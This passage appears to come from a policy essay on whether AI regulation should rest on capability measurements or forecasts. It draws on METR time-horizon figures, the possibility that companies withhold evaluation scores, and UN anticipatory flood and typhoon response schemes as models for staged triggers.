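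AI tests can lag in a similar way, because nobody can test a model before it exists. METR's 80% time horizon rose from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3.1 hours on 8 May. If a law took effect at three hours, the measure would have gone from half the threshold to above it in 18 days, which is too little time to build most safeguards.

Companies also run many of the tests themselves, so they could withhold a score that would trigger a costly duty. Forecasters underestimated 2025 progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that one reason was that they overestimated companies' reluctance to report high scores. But companies may behave differently when a score has legal consequences.

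### Preparing on a forecast, acting on a measurement

Forecasts and measurements fail in different ways, so a rule can use a forecast to start preparations and a measurement to impose the duty. The United Nations' flood scheme in Bangladesh already has a readiness stage, followed by an activation stage in which agencies distribute aid. The scheme began to respond after a ten-day forecast on 4 July 2020 gave a greater than 50% chance of severe flooding in the target area between 14 and 16 July, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data.

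Such schemes can be fast. In one response to Bangladesh's monsoon floods, the UN released money within hours of the trigger, and its partners helped about 220,000 people within five days, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. ReliefWeb reported that in July 2024 the UN acted four days before a flood, using both a global forecasting system and Bangladesh's own.

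Other triggers have performed badly. *Evaluating impact-based forecasting models for tropical cyclone anticipatory action* tested two models on Typhoon Kammuri, which hit the Philippines in 2019.

| Model | Time before landfall | Affected municipalities it identified | Share of its warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 81 hours | 3% | 75% |
| Simpler model adapted for the Philippines | 72 hours | 17% | 40% |

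Agencies can learn from such failures because storms and floods keep happening. Before the 2020 floods, analysts tested the Bangladesh triggers against past forecasts, and the agencies revised their thresholds as a result. AGI will first arrive only once, so nobody can learn from repeated events in the same way, but Metaculus could test a proposed rule against its forecasts since 2020. Before the rule took effect, the test would show how often it would have started and stopped, and how much of the forecast's movement came from newcomers.
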